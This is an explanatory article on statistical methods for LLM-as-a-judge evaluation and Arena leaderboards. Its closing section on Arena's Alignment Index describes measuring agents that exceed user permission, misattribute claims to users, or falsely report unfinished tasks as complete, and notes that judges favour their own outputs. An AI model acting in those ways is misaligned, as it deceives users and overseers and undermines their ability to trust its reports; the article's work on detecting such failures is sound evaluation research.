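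Real judges tend to make mistakes on the same battles. Suppose three quarters of battles are easy and each judge is right on 90% of them, while the rest contain a trap, such as a confident falsehood, that fools each judge 90% of the time. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall. The majority of five is right on 99.1% of the easy battles but only 0.9% of the battles with traps, or 74.6% in total. No panel of such judges can do better than 75%, because adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong on the battles with traps.

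For averaged scores, there is a simple formula. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, then n judges are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. In the example with traps ρ is 0.57, so five judges are worth 1.5 and an unlimited number would be worth 1.75.

On a leaderboard, a judge's random errors already average out over hundreds of prompts, so a panel mainly adds a mix of preferences. If each judge typically over- or underrates a given model by 30 points, independently of the others, averaging five judges reduces the error to about 13 points. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.7, the error is still about 26 points.

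### Adding judges and replacing them

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured these correlations in panels built by asking one model the same question up to five times, with some randomness in its answers. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for four Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for four MiniMax models. By the formula, five verdicts from a Qwen3 judge are equivalent to barely more than one independent verdict, and five from a MiniMax judge to about 1.3 or 1.4. Predictions of panel accuracy that assumed independence were typically wrong by 8 or 9 percentage points, and allowing for the correlation cut the error to less than one point.

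Their main illustration is a poor test of panels, though. The smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3% of LLMBar pairs when working alone and 48.2% as a panel of five. Voting shouldn't help a judge that is wrong more often than right, and if the panel's errors had been independent, it would have lowered accuracy to 43%.

Asking one model repeatedly also removes only its random errors, so panels that combine different models are more relevant. These panels too were less accurate than they would be if their members' errors were independent, but a panel can fall short of that level and still be more accurate than its individual members.

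The study also tested what happens when an operator replaces the judge with a larger or newer one:

| Test | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLMBar | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM (general pairs) | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Arena votes | 62.5% | 68.8% | MiMo-V2-Pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict (marks on three levels) | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

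A judge nearly 20 times as large was much better at spotting traps, somewhat better at predicting Arena votes, and no better on the other two tests. Among successive versions, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters clearly improved accuracy, on LLMBar and the Arena votes. Each new MiniMax release changed accuracy by 2.2 points at most.

Replacing a judge can still change a leaderboard substantially. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, note that Gemini 2.5's win rate on Arena-Hard falls from 79.0% with one judge to 49.1% with another, which moves it from 2nd to 8th. The published margins of error are about 2 points because they account only for the choice of prompts.

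Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges debate before deciding. Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 together reached 89.7% on LLMBar, 24 points more than in their first round. But GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% alone, so the weaker judge may have just adopted the stronger one's answers. The program also substituted a default verdict whenever it couldn't read a judge's reply, and kept no record of how often it did this, so Yang and colleagues don't treat the gain as evidence that debate works.

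### Panels that learn from data

A plain average gives every judge the same weight, however bad or redundant it is. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, trained a small model to combine ten judges instead. Each judge marked one quality, such as truthfulness or clarity, and the model learned to predict an overall preference score. These are the shares of variation in that score that each method explained, on a dataset of 2,000 answers:

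| Method | Variation explained |
| --- | --- |
| Best single judge | 35.3% |
| Average of ten judges | 49.8% |
| Linear rescaling of simple scores | 54.4% |
| Small neural network on all ten | 57.8% |

Panels can help, particularly when the judges assess different things. But more than half of the improvement over the plain average came from rescaling, which doesn't change the order of the answers, so a leaderboard would gain less from the learned weights than the table suggests.

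When Sprejer and colleagues distorted some judges' scales, for example by making them too generous, the plain average lost up to 40% of its explanatory power, while the learned panel lost little.

The preference scores came from a language model, not people. It played 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, and marked the answers as each of them. The panel may therefore have learned errors that language models share, which a panel of judges can't remove. Someone would have to repeat the experiment with human votes to find out.

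### Correcting a judge's win rate

Human votes make it possible to estimate a judge's errors and undo them. Take the battles between model A and an anchor, leaving out ties. Let t be the true-positive rate, the probability that the judge picks A when the voter does, and f the false-positive rate, the probability that the judge picks A when the voter picks the anchor. If voters prefer A in a share w of battles, the judge picks A in a share

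p = w · t + (1 − w) · f

Solving for w gives the correction:

w = (p − f) / (t − f)

If t is 80%, f is 30% and the judge gives A 65% of battles, then A's win rate among voters is 0.35/0.50, or 70%. On Arena's scale, A's lead over the anchor grows from 108 points to 147.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Its weakness, which also matters for judges, is that dividing by t − f magnifies every error. Errors double with the rates above and grow tenfold with a judge whose t is 55% and f is 45%.

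The operator has to estimate t and f from a limited number of votes. If the estimates come from 200 random battles in the example, the corrected win rate has a standard error of about 5.9 percentage points, even with unlimited judge verdicts. Using the 200 votes directly gives a standard error of 3.2 points. The correction is therefore worthwhile only if the operator can reuse the same t and f for other models.

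### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, makes better use of the votes. The operator has the judge decide a large number of battles and collects votes on a small random sample of them. The estimate is then

judge's win rate on all battles + (voters' win rate − judge's win rate) on the sample

For instance, suppose the judge picks model A as the winner in 65% of 10,000 battles. People also voted on 200 of these battles, and they picked A in 69% of them, while the judge picked A in 66%. The judge is 3 points too low on the sample, so the corrected win rate is 68%. This works whatever the judge's biases are, as long as the sample is drawn at random from the same model's battles.

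A poor judge can add more noise than it removes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes a refinement called PPI++, which starts from the voters' win rate on the sample and adjusts it by

λ · (judge's win rate on all battles − judge's win rate on the sample)

A λ of 1 gives the original method, and a λ of 0 uses only the votes. PPI++ sets λ to the value that makes the estimate most precise. For the judge with a t of 80% and an f of 30%, the original method has a standard error of 3.4 points, slightly higher than with the votes alone. The best λ, about 0.46, lowers it to 2.8 points.

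### How many votes a judge can save

With the best λ and unlimited free verdicts, the operator still needs a share 1 − r² of the votes that would give the same precision without a judge. Here r is the correlation between verdicts and votes. For two evenly matched models and a judge with no overall lean towards either, r is twice the agreement minus one:

| Agreement with voters | Votes saved |
| --- | --- |
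| 67% | 12% |
| 80% | 36% |
| 90% | 64% |

The judges in DSArena agreed with voters about 67% of the time, so they could have replaced only about one vote in eight. Disagreement among voters also limits how many votes a better judge could replace.

A stricter limit applies when a judge marks answers right or wrong and is no better at it than the model is at answering. Suppose the model is right with probability q and the judge's marks are equally accurate. The judge is most informative if it sometimes rejects a right answer but never accepts a wrong one. In that case r² is 1 − 1/(2q), so the operator still needs 1/(2q) of the labels, or 62.5% for a model that is right 80% of the time and 52.6% for one that is right 95% of the time. The share never falls below half, and a less accurate judge saves fewer labels (unless it is so bad that reversing its verdicts would help).

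This limit matters most for the newest models, which may be as good as any available judge. An operator can avoid it by using a judge that grades answers better than it writes them, which is possible because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. The only other way is to assume something about how the judge grades the new model, such as that it makes the same errors as it did with older models.

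Operators also need human labels to measure how good a judge is, but they can use fewer by choosing which items people label. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) draws 20 random samples and has other language models mark the whole set. People then label the sample on which the judge's correlation with the other models is closest to that correlation over the whole set. This took 32.5% fewer labels than random selection. The method depends on the other models being a fair guide to where people and the judge differ, so a blind spot shared by all the models could make it fail.

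### Sharing one calibration between models

Reusing t and f removes the need for votes on each new model. But a judge may assess one model better than another, and Fiedler found in May 2026 that the result can then point in the wrong direction with high confidence.

The comparison was between two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was in truth 4.8 percentage points more accurate. These are the estimates of its lead with Mistral Large as the judge:

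| Method | Gemma's lead | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction made the error far worse. The reason is visible in the formula. When two models share t and f, the difference between their corrected scores is

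(p₁ − p₂) / (t − f)

which is just the raw difference divided by t − f. For any judge better than chance, sharing the rates can never change which model is ahead, so it can't correct a judge that has them in the wrong order. It only widens the gap. Here t − f was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. Dividing −12.7 by 0.38 gives about −33, the estimate in the table.

PPI++ found the right leader but exaggerated the lead threefold, perhaps because Gemma happened to do unusually well on the labelled questions. Fiedler recommends publishing t − f for each model and warns against using the same rates for different models when it differs. But a shared correction can mislead even when the models pass that check. In mathematics, the difference in t − f could have been due to chance and the two models were practically level, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

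Self-preference makes these rates differ between models, so a shared calibration can't remove this bias. An operator needs either separate votes for each model or a bias term in the ranking model.

#### Limiting the judge's possible error rates

With few labels, separate rates are too uncertain to be useful, as the interval of −63.5 to 52.8 shows. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate a model's failure rate and the judge's t and f together by maximum likelihood, keeping t and f within set limits. For example, if the judge caught 16 of 20 human-labelled failures, their method would keep t between about 67% and 87%. These are 75% intervals, so the true rates will sometimes lie outside them. The researchers accept the resulting bias in exchange for steadier estimates.

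The method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%. A version that treats battles differently according to the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarcest. These figures correspond to reductions of about 5% and 16% in root mean squared error. The gains are useful but modest, probably because the limits come from the same few labels as everything else.

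### Estimating Arena scores from verdicts

Kargi and Salinas's method, from June 2026, needs no human votes for the model being tested. They had each of eight judges decide about 25,000 battles from a public set of Arena votes on 55 models. Rankings based on wins and losses had correlations of 0.87 to 0.98 with the human ranking. But the scores were off by an average of 45.9 points, because strong models scored too high and weak ones too low.

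The gaps were too wide partly because a verdict hides how close a battle was. If 60% of people prefer A's answer to every prompt and a judge always picks the more popular answer, A wins 60% of votes but all of the verdicts. Kargi and Salinas therefore replaced each win or loss with a probability based on s, the gap between the marks out of ten that the judge gave the two answers:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·s))

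They fitted β to human votes on the other 54 models. With Qwen3.5-27B as judge, β was 0.60, so a one-mark gap counts as a 65% chance of winning and a four-mark gap as 92%. Using these probabilities in the usual Bradley–Terry fit reduced the average error from 45.9 points to 17.9 but hardly changed the order of the models.

They made the interval around a new model's score wide enough to cover about 90% of the method's misses on models with known human scores. Depending on the judge, the intervals were 74 to 143 points wide, down from 132 to 261 without the probabilities. Even 74 points is nearly three times the gap between first and tenth place on Arena in late November 2026. A developer can use the method to predict roughly where a new model will place, but not whether it will reach the top ten.

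This calibration is also shared, since β comes from other models' battles. The intervals account for the resulting errors only if the new model resembles the old ones. A developer who trains a model to score well with the judge breaks that assumption. Kargi and Salinas also acknowledge that the method doesn't remove a judge's preference for models from its own family.

### Calibrating to biased voters

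All of these corrections assume that the human labels are correct. When the labels are votes, a judge that does not share one of the voters' biases appears to make errors, and the correction reintroduces that bias.

Jung and colleagues found that voters picked the right answer 74% of the time when only one was right. If model A is right in 80% of such battles, a judge that always picks the right answer gives A 80% of the wins. Voters who are right 74% of the time give it 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26, or 64%. Calibrating the judge to those voters would cut A's lead from 241 points to 103, even though the judge made no mistakes.

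That result is right only for predicting votes. To measure correctness, an operator can use the same formulas with specialists' labels or known answers. A learned panel has the same problem. When Sprejer and colleagues compressed half of the simulated people's scores towards the middle of the scale, the share of variation the panel explained fell below 40%.

### User signals and automated graders on Arena

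Arena now combines people's reactions with automated grading. In June 2026 it launched a leaderboard for agents, which can search the web, write files and run commands over many steps. According to its launch post (Arena, 2026), users get one randomly chosen model per session instead of comparing two answers. A model's score is how much better or worse its sessions go than those of an average model. Because models are assigned at random, differences in users or tasks should even out over many sessions.

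The first version had five signals. One of them, calls to tools that don't exist, has since gone, and the help page by Arena (2026) lists the four that now count equally towards the overall score:

| Signal | Evidence | Who or what decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task Completion | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" | The user |
| Praise vs Complaint | The user's messages | The user, as classified by Arena |
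| Steerability | The user's corrections and reactions | The user, as classified by Arena |
| Bash Reliability | Commands the agent runs and their results | A language-model judge |

Only the first is a human verdict in the way a vote is. Arena's pages don't say what classifies the messages for the next two, but it is presumably software, since there are more than a million sessions. For Bash Reliability, Arena used simple rules to decide whether a command had failed through the agent's own mistake. It replaced them with a judge in October 2026 because the rules had counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures and had missed some real failures.

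The mix of signals affects the ranking. On 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 was 107 points ahead of every other model overall on Arena's *Coding Index* (2026). On Task Completion alone, it was 8 points behind Claude Sonnet 5.5, so its overall lead came from the other signals.

Random assignment makes whole sessions comparable, but not necessarily the sessions in which users chose to give feedback. If users of a bad agent tend to leave without clicking anything, and Arena excludes those sessions, the agent's approval rate will be too high.

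#### The Alignment Index

In October 2026 Arena added the Alignment Index, which compared 27 models over 90,000 sessions at launch (Arena, 2026). It counts three kinds of failure: acting beyond what the user asked for or permitted, attributing something to the user that the evidence contradicts, and claiming that an unfinished task is complete. Arena defines these failures on its help page but doesn't say there who or what detects them. The grader is probably a language model, because people would need 15,000 hours to read all the sessions at ten minutes each.

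Users' reactions couldn't replace such a grader. Someone who believes an agent's false claim to have run a check may well click "approve", so a grader calibrated to approvals would learn to miss the most convincing deceptions. But an automated grader may be biased too. Arena reported in September 2026 that language-model judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. Judging whether an agent deleted a file without permission depends less on taste than judging which answer is better, but a grader could still be more lenient toward reasoning that resembles its own.

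Specialists could read a random sample of sessions and correct the grader's failure rates with prediction-powered inference. They would need a separate sample for each model, including sessions the grader had marked as clean, because any deceptions it missed would be in those sessions.
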